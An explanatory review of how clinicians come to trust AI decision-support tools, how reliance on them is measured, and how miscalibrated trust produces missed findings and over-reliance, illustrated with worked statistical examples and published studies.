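# Clinicians' trust in AI decision support: how it forms, how it goes wrong, and what that does to vigilance

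## What clinical AI decision support is and what it means to trust it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The advice may be a warning that two drugs interact, a number for the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a box around a shadow on a scan, or a written diagnosis with reasons. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, and the newer ones learn from data. The newer ones are usually right, but there is often no visible sign when they are wrong, so the clinician has to decide how much to rely on them.

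In a hypothetical case, a doctor working at night in an emergency department opens the chest X-ray of a 61-year-old man with a cough. A program has already analysed the film. It draws a box around anything that looks like a tumour, a collapsed lung or pneumonia, and has drawn none here. The doctor glances over the lungs, sees nothing suspicious either, and sends the man home. Both the program and the doctor have missed a one-centimetre nodule behind the heart, where the shadows overlap.

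She may have trusted the machine too much, but we can't tell from the story so far.

### Kinds of advice, and when it arrives

Alerts are the oldest kind of support. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of thirty years of research, describes the early systems as sets of fixed rules. The software compares a new prescription with a list of dangerous drug combinations, or a laboratory value with a threshold, and interrupts the doctor when a rule applies. A risk score condenses many items in a patient's record into one probability, which hospitals often turn into an alert by picking a cut-off. The program in the X-ray case is an example of a third kind, image marking. The newest kind uses large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review written for medical librarians,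 covers one such tool. The clinician types a question in ordinary language, with details of the case if she likes, and gets a written answer with references.

Errors look different in each type of tool. A false alert or a misplaced box is visible on the screen, so the clinician can look at it and disagree. When a tool misses a nodule, it leaves the film unmarked, as it would for a healthy person. When an LLM leaves a disease out of its list of possible diagnoses, the list still looks full, and nothing in it shows that the disease is missing.

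The advice can also come before or after the clinician's own reading. In the emergency department, it came first. If the hospital had set the program up as a second reader, the doctor would have recorded her own finding before seeing the boxes, and any disagreement would have been visible. When the advice comes first, nobody learns what the clinician would have thought without it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, adds two arrangements that fit neither order neatly. In "propose-and-verify" work, the AI drafts and the clinician corrects and signs. In triage, software sorts the queue or determines which cases need a human, so it shapes the doctor's work before she opens a film. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sees the clinician's job generally shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output.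 That arrangement relies on people to review effectively and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they sometimes don't.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research borrows its definition of trust from management theory. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. Wong and colleagues apply this definition to medicine, saying that a clinician trusts a system when she is willing to depend on its recommendations despite having little ability to check them. Trust in this sense requires risk, so when nothing is at stake, the clinician's attitude counts as confidence rather than trust.

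*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review from engineering psychology, defines trust slightly differently, as an attitude of expecting that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Researchers sometimes misunderstand each other because an attitude isn't quite the same as a willingness, but both definitions distinguish trust from what the clinician then does.

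Reliance is how the doctor acts on the advice, whether she accepts it, checks it or overrides it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex and its situations too unpredictable for anyone to understand it completely, which fairly describes most software that learns from data. They also point out that reliance comes in degrees. The doctor might skip the lungs altogether, glance at them, as she did, or read the whole film and use the boxes only as a reminder.

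Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Lee and See divide its basis into performance, process and purpose. For the X-ray program, performance is how many nodules it finds. Process is how it works and whether its procedures are sound. Purpose is what its makers built it to do. Purpose is easy to forget, but even a program that is very good at detecting pneumonia deserves no trust on tumours if it was built only for pneumonia.

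Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each occur without the others. If the program misses most nodules behind the heart, it is untrustworthy for this film whatever the doctor thinks of it. She may still trust it because it was right about the last three hundred films, none of which had a nodule there. Or she may rely on it without trusting it, sending the man home when it marks nothing on his film because fourteen people are waiting and the radiologist doesn't arrive until seven. A colleague on the day shift might trust the program completely but never rely on it, because the hospital's rules require a radiologist to read every film. Someone who watched only what these two doctors did would misjudge how much each of them trusts the program.

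### Trust from judgment and trust from feeling

People also trust for different reasons. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, surveyed 194 managers and professionals about their trust in colleagues and distinguished two forms. Cognitive trust is based on evidence that the other person is competent and reliable, while affective trust is based on an emotional bond and a sense that each cares about the other. The two tended to occur together (a correlation of 0.63) but were statistically distinct.

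In the same study, McAllister predicted that people who trust a colleague's competence monitor that colleague less, but he could not test this. Answers to his questions about monitoring and self-protection (keeping a backup plan ready, for instance) were so strongly negatively correlated with answers about cognitive trust that he could not separate the two measures, and he dropped the monitoring measure. Among colleagues, trusting someone's work and not checking it may be close to the same thing. One questionnaire about human colleagues can't settle the matter for software, but it gives some reason to expect that scrutiny of software will also fall as trust rises.

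Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) criticize the division itself. In *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, they combined 184 studies and examined the common questionnaires. They concluded that "affective" trust, as researchers define and measure it, consists largely of beliefs about a relationship and contains rather little emotion. They prefer to treat trust as a single willingness that can have many grounds.

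Half of what McAllister calls affective trust is missing with software, because an X-ray program gives no reason to think that it cares about the user in return. Cognitive trust, the willingness to depend on a system because one judges it competent and reliable, remains central. Feelings still affect trust, however. Glikson and Woolley, in a 2020 review of research on human trust in AI, kept the distinction between cognitive and emotional trust and tied emotional trust to human-like features in particular. Wong and colleagues likewise report that a human-like voice or tone can raise trust at the start and inflate expectations. A chatbot that writes in a sympathetic tone has more of these features than software that draws boxes on an X-ray, which has few.

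### Too much trust, too little, and the errors that follow

Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches its accuracy, both overall and on the case at hand. Overtrust is more trust than the system's accuracy warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See use separate terms for behaviour, calling it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject its capabilities.

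Medicine has old examples of both too little trust and too much. Wong and colleagues describe medication alerts that go off so often, and so rarely matter, that doctors click past even the important ones. They also cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software failures gravely injured patients while its operators relied too heavily on the automation.

Wrong advice can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on the advice, for example by ordering an unnecessary biopsy after the program marks the shadow of a rib. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem, such as a nodule behind the heart, because the system did not flag it. Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice in place of one's own search and judgment.

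How much weight an AI program's output deserves depends partly on the program's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate of the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all patients who have the disease. Suppose the X-ray program's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and it is run on 1,000 routine films, 10 of which show a nodule. It flags 9 of those 10 films and 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 flagged films, about 8%, therefore show a nodule, while 891 of the 892 unflagged films do not.

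If the same program is used in a chest clinic where 300 of every 1,000 films show a nodule, it marks 270 of those and 70 clean films, so 79% of its marks are correct. But 30 of the 660 unmarked films, or one in 22, also contain a nodule. An unmarked film is therefore about forty times as likely to contain a nodule as in the previous setting.

This is why the missed nodule doesn't prove overtrust. On routine films, a doctor who accepts every empty result will be right 891 times out of 892, and her time may be better spent on other work than on looking for the one miss. Her trust could still be about right on average but far too high for this patient, depending on what she could have known about his film. If he has smoked for forty years and is losing weight, he belongs to a group with a much higher base rate. If the manufacturer had warned that the program performs badly behind the heart,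 she had a reason to look there.

### Two meanings of vigilance

In the study of monitoring work, vigilance means staying ready to notice something rare, as a radar operator does when waiting for a blip. An error in generally good advice is this kind of event, and a rate of one in 892 makes it very rare. AHRQ warns of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because they believe it is reliable. If an AI seldom errs, clinicians may grow less watchful over time and miss the few errors it does make.

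Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "vigilance" in a different sense, to mean being careful about whether to believe a claim. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and that these keep communication worthwhile despite the risk.

A doctor can scrutinize what a program tells her without looking for what it missed, or the reverse. She might examine every box it draws on a chest film and reject the false ones, yet miss a nodule because she never looked at the lung outside the boxes. Where the program has marked nothing, she has no mark to question and can find the nodule only by looking at the lungs properly. A written diagnosis from an LLM, by contrast, is full of claims, and someone has to doubt the false one.

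Sperber and colleagues also distinguish vigilance towards a speaker's competence from vigilance towards a speaker's honesty. They consider honesty the larger problem, because other people's interests rarely match our own exactly. With the X-ray program, competence seems to matter more to the doctor, because although its maker has something to sell, the program has no intention of deceiving her about this patient. They say that whether vigilance towards competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is. The effort is a problem here because, to check an empty film properly, the doctor has to read it as carefully as she would without the program, which then saves her no time.

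### How many clinicians use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of those who answered the question used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. An AMA press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives a figure of 81%, but that includes another 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers, so 72% is the better measure of actual use.

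Most of that use is reading and paperwork. In the AMA survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to document visits and billing, and 28% to summarise charts. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Drafting a discharge letter isn't decision support in the strict sense, but AI summaries can still affect clinical decisions. A doctor who reads a summary instead of the chart can miss an allergy that the summary left out, which is an omission error.

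Usage logs are firmer evidence than surveys, which rely on what people say they do. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 analysis of usage logs covering some 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 51.9% of physicians' queries concerned clinical decisions, including 33.1% on treatment and management and 13.9% on diagnosis. It also notes that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. This is a sensible use of a reference tool, but it also means that clinicians often consult it on topics where they are least able to spot a mistake.

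A good deal of what researchers know about trust in AI comes from people looking at images, but clinicians now do much of their work with AI in text. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned the interpretation of diagnostic tests, many of them scans, and 11 concerned administration and documentation. Radiologists are also among the lighter users of OpenEvidence.

Use of AI is also more common than trust in it. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, and Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% used AI at work while 37% called AI tools trustworthy. Only 19% of respondents in the United States called them trustworthy, compared with 54% in Japan. The American figure is compatible with the AMA's 72% because doctors can rely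 on a tool without trusting it, as when a doctor lets software she distrusts draft a letter.

The same respondents rated specialised clinical tools above general-purpose ones for reliability and safety, but a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found general-purpose models more accurate in its tests. The study, covered in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, compared OpenEvidence and another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. The general models did better in all three comparisons. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and the best general model 97.4%. Twelve clinicians also preferred the general models' answers to 100 real queries from physicians, without knowing which system had written which answer. Answering benchmark questions differs from caring for patients,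 and a clinician may have good reason to value a tool that supplies references she can check.

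## How trust calibration is defined and measured

In the Elsevier survey, American clinicians were much less likely than Japanese clinicians to call AI tools trustworthy. The survey did not measure how accurate their tools were, or for which patients, so it can't show whether the Americans trust AI too little or the Japanese too much. Much of the research also measures trust without measuring accuracy.

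### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a system. The first is calibration, which they show on a graph of trust against capability. Trust that matches capability lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust below.

Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in a system's capability. Suppose a hospital replaces a program that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time, and its doctors' trust falls from 90% to 87%. Their trust has poor resolution because it barely changed despite a large drop in accuracy.

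Specificity concerns what the trust is attached to. With high functional specificity, a radiologist trusts an X-ray program on pneumonia but doubts it on nodules if it detects pneumonia well and nodules poorly. With high temporal specificity, her trust reflects the current moment or situation, such as a badly positioned film, as well as the program's long-run record.

Clinicians' trust varies with the situation. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, found that 75% trusted AI for stable ward patients but only 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care. This difference might be specificity, with trust following the AI's accuracy for each group, or it might be ordinary caution about sicker patients. Such caution is sensible because high stakes are a reason to check advice more carefully even when it is no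 less accurate. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing the AI's accuracy for each group of patients.

### Right on average, useless case by case

Suppose an X-ray program is right on 90% of films overall. It is right 98% of the time on four-fifths of them, but only 58% of the time on the remaining fifth, where old scars or the shadow of the heart make the films harder to classify. A doctor who puts 90% trust in every output is perfectly calibrated on average, but only because two errors cancel out. She trusts the program slightly too little on the easy films, so she spends extra time on them, and far too much on the hard ones, where her own reading is the only safeguard.

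*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that how often people follow an AI's advice does not determine how accurate their decisions are. Suppose an AI answers 70% of a series of yes-or-no questions correctly, and someone follows its advice on 70% of them. Her accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, even though her rate of reliance matches the AI's accuracy and so seems right. She gets every question right if she overrides only wrong advice, but only 40% right if she overrides only correct advice.

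If a clinician accepts 70% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time, but can't tell good advice from bad, her overrides fall at random. She is right when she accepts correct advice (70% of 70%, or 49% of cases) and when she overrides wrong advice (30% of 30%, or 9%), for a total of 58%. She would have been right in 70% of cases by accepting everything. Matching her acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is therefore a bad policy if she can't tell which advice is wrong, even though it sounds like good calibration.

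Schoeffer and colleagues therefore separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. They score quality from 0 to 1, based on where the final accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for that amount of reliance. The score is useful, but it isn't a pure measure of how well a person tells right advice from wrong, because it can also change with how much advice she follows. With the same 70% accurate AI, a person who overrides at random scores 0.5 if she follows half the advice and 0.3 if she follows 70% of it.

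Clinicians might also fail to rely on AI appropriately for more than one reason. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), criticizes the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In their view, this definition mixes up a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right with a poor decision about the case at hand. A hospital may be able to correct the mistaken belief by publishing the AI's accuracy, but that won't help a doctor who overlooks the signs that a particular output is wrong.

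The usual definition is also unfair to people because it relies on hindsight. As with the missed nodule, accepting advice that proves wrong may have been the best decision available, but a researcher who knows the final diagnosis will still record it as over-reliance.

### Asking clinicians how much they trust

Most researchers who measure trust rely on self-report. In Strong and colleagues' review, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust explicitly did so mainly this way. Wong and colleagues also find that questionnaires dominate in medical AI, and they see no consensus on how to quantify the best level of trust.

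Questionnaires are useful for measuring trust because trust is an attitude, and people can report their attitudes. But a score of 5 out of 7 has no natural equivalent in accuracy, so it is unclear whether that score is too high for a program that is right 90% of the time. To address this, researchers can ask people how likely the advice is to be correct, or infer that belief from how far people's own estimates move after the advice.

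Questionnaire scores also predict behaviour rather weakly. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested a new questionnaire partly on 146 people whose first decision about how urgently a case needed care differed from the AI's recommendation. Trust scores correlated at 0.35 with reliance on the advice, accounting for about 12% of the variation. The correlation was 0.24 for an older questionnaire about automated systems and 0.07 for a measure of people's general tendency to trust. These weak correlations are partly expected, since workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, but they make a trust score a poor substitute for observing what people do.

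The gap can be large in clinicians as well. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short written cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. On a 7-point scale, participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in the right ones. Judging by the questionnaire alone, they appeared to have noticed that something was wrong.

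Participants nevertheless accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the right ones (112 of 680). A person whose trust rating falls from 6 to 5 may still accept a recommendation. The true acceptance rates may be slightly higher, because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections. The setting was also artificial, since no hospital would knowingly buy a system that is wrong more than half the time, and participants came from an online panel where professions were self-reported. The experiment is better evidence that trust ratings can fail to match actions than of how often nurses accept bad advice at work.

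It also shows how much a single acceptance rate leaves out. Participants accepted 66% of all recommendations from a system that was right 48% of the time, so they accepted too many overall. But they accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

### A thousand cases

The behavioural measures are easiest to compare using one set of invented numbers. For each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a clinician gives an initial answer, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer.

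| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Clinician wrong at first | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Alone, the clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Assume that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. She then gets the 740 right and the 40 wrong, and everything else depends on the 220 disagreements. Let p be the share of the 160 cases in which she adopts the AI's correct answer, and q the share of the 60 in which she adopts its wrong one. She gains 160p correct answers from the first group and keeps 60 − 60q in the second. The accuracy of the team is therefore

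(740 + 160p + 60 − 60q) / 1,000 = (800 + 160p − 60q) / 1,000.

If she adopts the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements regardless of who is right, p and q are both 0.9 and the team scores 89.0%, just below the AI's own 90%. If, in those disagreements, she still adopts 90% of the AI's correct answers but only half of its wrong ones, q falls to 0.5 and the team scores 91.4%. A team outscores its AI only when the clinician's overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

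Four clinicians with different habits would look like this:

| Clinician's habit | p | q | Agrees with AI | Switches when they disagree | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 0 | 78.0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adopts nearly all advice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 97.8% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Resists half the bad advice | 0.90 | 0.50 | 95.4% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| Never misled, but resists much good advice | 0.56 | 0 | 87.0% | 40.9% | 89.0% |

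The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is a bad measure of reliance because the clinician who ignores the AI still agrees with it in 780 cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the person's first answer already matched the advice.

The switching rate avoids this problem by counting only disagreements, but it does not reflect who was right. A clinician who switches in 174 of the 220 cases might be the third one in the table, with 144 good switches and 30 bad ones. She could also have made 114 good switches and accepted all 60 errors, and the team would then score 85.4%.

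When the task is to estimate a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the AI puts it at 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 30 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 0.75. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis (2026), *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prints the fraction upside down. The measure picks up partial reliance, which accept-or-reject measures can't, but a weight of 0.75 is desirable only if 60% was closer to the truth than 20%. The measure is also undefined when the doctor's first estimate equals the AI's.

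Team accuracy measures whether decisions are correct, but clinicians with very different habits can get the same score. In the table, the clinician who adopts nearly all of the AI's advice and the one who is never misled by it both reach 89.0%, although they would need opposite kinds of training.

Accuracy can also improve without better judgment, because a clinician who is less accurate than the AI can do better simply by following it more. If p and q both rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the team's accuracy goes from 86.0% to 89.0%, although the clinician is no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that could separate greater reliance from better judgment. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both the photographs and the technical specifications. Some participants could see whether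 the two assessments agreed. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that it was correct. Seeing agreement still made participants follow the advice more, right or wrong. The task wasn't medical, but a hospital that tested a similar display by team accuracy alone could easily mistake greater reliance for better judgment.

Separate rates for right and wrong advice, here p and q, are the most informative of the simple measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 10 reported a version of p, called relative AI reliance. Nine reported relative self-reliance, which is 1 − q, the share of cases in which people stick to a correct answer against wrong advice. The gap between p and q is the closest behavioural measure of whether clinicians adjust their trust to the case. When p equals q, the clinician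 accepts good and bad corrections at the same rate.

### What the separate rates leave out

Even these rates depend on which cases are counted, so three papers could report different over-reliance rates for the same clinician without any of them miscalculating. The clinician with q = 0.5 abandons a correct answer for a wrong one in 30 cases, which is 50% of the 60 cases in which the AI could have misled her. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for over-reliance that divides by all initial disagreements, which makes it 30 out of 220, or 14%. Under what they call the traditional view, any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice counts, including the 40 cases in which she was wrong from the start, which makes it 70 out of 100, or 70%.

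It is debatable whether the 40 belong in the count, because the AI didn't change her answer. But she might have looked again if it had said nothing, or doubted herself if it had disagreed. Measures based on changed answers don't detect this false reassurance. Eye-tracking may come closer, since it records whether a radiologist searched the film, and Wong and colleagues consider it comparatively mature in radiology.

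To calculate p and q, researchers also need to record the clinician's answer before she sees the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this two-step design. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include an initial answer made without advice, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. A hospital whose software marks the film before anyone reads it can't assume that its doctors will behave like participants in a two-step experiment.

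Another weakness of this literature is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices. The measures also suit questions with one right answer. An LLM's treatment plan may name the right drug at the wrong dose, and a doctor who prescribes the drug but corrects the dose has neither accepted nor rejected the plan. In addition, q does not distinguish between accepting advice to order an unnecessary scan and accepting advice that misses a cancer.

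### Physicians ranking an agentic AI

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure trust and accuracy together. They define an agentic AI as a model that uses outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it reasons, and that lets the user see the steps. They gave 315 difficult cases with images, mostly from examinations and textbooks, to OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o. Three physicians, who didn't know which model had written each answer, ranked the three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them.

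The physicians also compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3 and preferred the agentic version's in 265 cases (84%). In almost half of those, the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. The physicians ranked the agentic version's answer first more often when they preferred its reasoning (153 of 265 cases) than when they did not (1 of 50).

Yan and colleagues then counted a first place as trust and any lower place as a lack of it. For the agentic model they report over-reliance of 23.9% (49 cases) and aversion of 4.6% (5 cases). These percentages can't share a denominator, since 49 cases out of 315 would be 15.6%. The model was right in 34.9% of cases, which is 110, and wrong in 205. Over-reliance is thus 49 of the 205 wrong answers, and aversion is 5 of the 110 right ones (4.5%, a small discrepancy with the printed figure). The rest of the matrix follows from the totals:

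| Agentic model's answer | Ranked first | Ranked second or third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 105 | 5 | 110 |
| Wrong | 49 | 156 | 205 |

For o3 without tools, over-reliance was 27.4% (67 of roughly 245 wrong answers) and aversion was 52.9% (37 of roughly 70 right answers).

The physicians ranked 95% of the agentic model's right answers first and only 24% of its wrong ones, which suggests they were very discerning, but ranking an answer first isn't the same as deciding to accept it. One of the three answers had to come first even when all of them were wrong, and the scoring counted that as over-reliance. When two models were right, only one could come first, and the scoring counted the other as a case of aversion. This matters most for the version without tools. The physicians put the agentic version first nearly every time it was right, so when both versions were right, the one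 without tools was almost always counted as a case of aversion. Its 52.9% aversion rate may largely be a product of the scoring.

The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret, because each model could name up to five answers and another LLM marked the output as right if it contained the reference answer. The physicians didn't record their own diagnoses first, so p and q can't be calculated.

A simpler figure is reasonably sound. Of the 154 agentic answers that a physician ranked as most worth adopting, 49 (nearly a third) were wrong. This is arguably more useful to a patient than the 23.9%, because it counts only answers that doctors favoured.

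### Feeling calibrated

A much easier method is to ask people whether their trust is well calibrated. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, who were mostly in their twenties and not selected as clinicians. Each person chose one AI system they had used and rated it on a series of statements. Trust calibration was measured by how strongly people agreed that their trust matched the system's performance and that they could judge when to trust it.

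People who trusted their system more also felt that their trust was better calibrated (a standardized coefficient of 0.63), and those who felt better calibrated said they relied on the system more (0.60). Rehman states that this is perceived calibration. The survey didn't measure any system's accuracy or record which kind of system each person had in mind.

The link between trust and feeling calibrated is a reason for caution. Someone who distrusts a bad system is well calibrated, so actual calibration should rise with trust only where trust is warranted. Rehman acknowledges that the link may arise because people who trust a system feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive.

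The emergency doctor from the earlier example would probably agree with every statement in the survey, because her trust matches the program's record as far as she knows it. Unless someone tells her about a later scan, she will remember the film with the missed nodule as another that the program got right.

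## How clinicians come to trust or distrust a system

The emergency doctor thinks well of the X-ray program partly because of films like that one, where she never learned of the mistake. But she must have had some opinion of the program on her first night with it, before it had read any films for her.

### Trust before the first case

Some people trust more readily than others. Lee and See report that this tendency has the most influence when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. Being trusting isn't the same as being gullible. They cite an experiment, with automation of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. One surprising experiment is weak evidence, but the result fits other research in which trusting people were better at judging whom to trust.

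Clinicians' general attitudes to AI also seem to be a poor guide to whether they trust particular advice. Before seeing their 21 cases, the nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues rated their trust in AI in general. These ratings were not clearly linked to their trust in the individual recommendations, but how much they wanted to use AI at work was. The two attitudes probably overlap, so the analysis may have attributed a shared effect to only one of them.

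People who are more trusting of others do not necessarily trust software more. Lee and See cite an older survey in which Americans trusted other people more than Japanese respondents did. The Elsevier survey found the opposite order for trust in AI tools.

Clinicians learn most of what they know about a new program from other people. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who had worked with AI. Sixteen said the institution behind a system influenced their trust, and they tended to prefer universities, university hospitals and non-commercial groups to private companies. Adoption by a reputable hospital, endorsement by a major radiological society or European certification raised their trust further. Ten said colleagues' opinions influenced them, especially good experiences reported by peers they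 respected.

Seventeen of the 18 also named accuracy and reliability, and most of them ranked these first. Two said that a reputable institution might get them to try a system, but that accuracy would decide whether they adopted it. The interviewers' list of topics included the developer's reputation, so the 16 radiologists who mentioned it may not all have done so unprompted. The radiologists may also be wrong about what influences them.

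A good reputation is indirect evidence. Lee and See name three grounds of trust (performance, process and purpose), and people who lack information on one ground infer it from another. A radiologist who hears that a university hospital built a program may infer that its makers wanted to help patients, that they therefore tested it carefully, and that it therefore finds most nodules. Any of these inferences can be wrong. A well-meaning university team may have had too few films to train on, and a commercial company may have paid for a large trial.

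The radiologists also wanted more direct evidence. Eleven mentioned peer-reviewed studies of performance, and nine wanted to know which patients the training data came from. The source matters because a program that works well on one hospital's patients and scanners may do worse on another's.

Regulatory clearance is indirect evidence too. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession, regardless of the particular engineer's ability. Certification can build trust in software in the same way, but it applies to a stated use, and the emergency doctor can't learn from it how often the program misses nodules behind the heart.

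Colleagues can tell a clinician how a system performs in their own hospital, which certification does not show. But their opinions are often not independent. If ten doctors trust a system because the head of radiology praised it, an eleventh who asks all ten learns only the head of radiology's opinion. Even doctors who speak from their own experience usually pass on an impression ("it's pretty good") rather than a count of cases.

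According to Lee and See, trust is fairly stable when it rests on several grounds and fragile when it rests on only one. A radiologist who knows only that a program has done well so far may give up on it after a bad week. If she also knows that it struggles with badly positioned films, she can discount those errors and keep trusting it on other films. But stable trust isn't always deserved. A developer's fame, for example, might help a program keep its users' trust through errors that should have ended it.

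The order in which the grounds for trust appear may also matter. Lee and See describe a field study by Zuboff in which industrial operators facing new technology began with trial and error, then came to understand how it worked, and only then developed faith in it. Radiologists may follow something closer to the reverse order, since they often hear who made a program before they see what it does.

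### How many cases it takes to learn a system's accuracy

Wong and colleagues use a model of trust from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which the results of relying on a system shape the user's later view of it. A poor or inflated first impression should therefore correct itself with use, but this takes many cases.

Suppose a manufacturer states that its program is right 95% of the time, and a doctor wants to know whether the true figure in her department is only 90%. She checks a series of cases against the final diagnosis. She accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the manufacturer's figure if it is true (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the lower figure if that is the true one (the power). The number of cases she needs is

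n = [(1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 185.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square roots measure how much single right-or-wrong results vary at each level of accuracy, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the difference she is trying to detect. In 185 cases, a program that is 95% accurate makes about 9 errors and one that is 90% accurate makes 18 or 19. With far fewer cases, chance makes the two programs hard to tell apart. In 20 cases, for example, the more accurate program is expected to make one error and the other two.

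A clinician who fully checks five cases a week needs about 37 weeks to test a program against its stated figure, and she may have to start again if the software is updated during that time. Comparing two programs with each other, with no stated figure to test against, takes about 435 checked cases of each.

Even these figures are too favorable to the X-ray program, because they combine all its types of error. To learn whether it finds 95% or 90% of nodules, the doctor needs about 185 films that contain one. Only 10 in 1,000 routine films do, so she would have to read about 18,500 films, which would take more than 460 shifts at 40 films a shift. The 300 films on which she had seen the program do well would have contained only about three nodules.

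When errors are rare, clinicians also struggle to judge a system's reliability from their own experience. If a system errs once in 200 cases, the chance that it makes no error in 100 cases is 0.995 to the power of 100, or 61%. Most clinicians who use it for 100 cases will therefore never have seen it fail, however carefully they check. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a clinician needs about 600 cases. By the usual 95% standard, 100 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of almost 3%, about six times the actual rate.

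Clinicians can sometimes learn faster than they would by counting a system's right and wrong answers, because a single error may tell them more than the count does. A radiologist who sees the program mark a nipple shadow as a nodule learns that it could make the same mistake on other films with a nipple shadow. To learn this, she has to notice the error and understand its cause. If she can't inspect how the software works, she may never work out which other films are affected.

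### What clinicians find out afterwards

All of this assumes that the doctor learns the right answer for each case, but often she learns it months later or not at all. The man with the missed nodule might get his diagnosis a year later at another hospital, where nobody has a reason to tell the emergency department.

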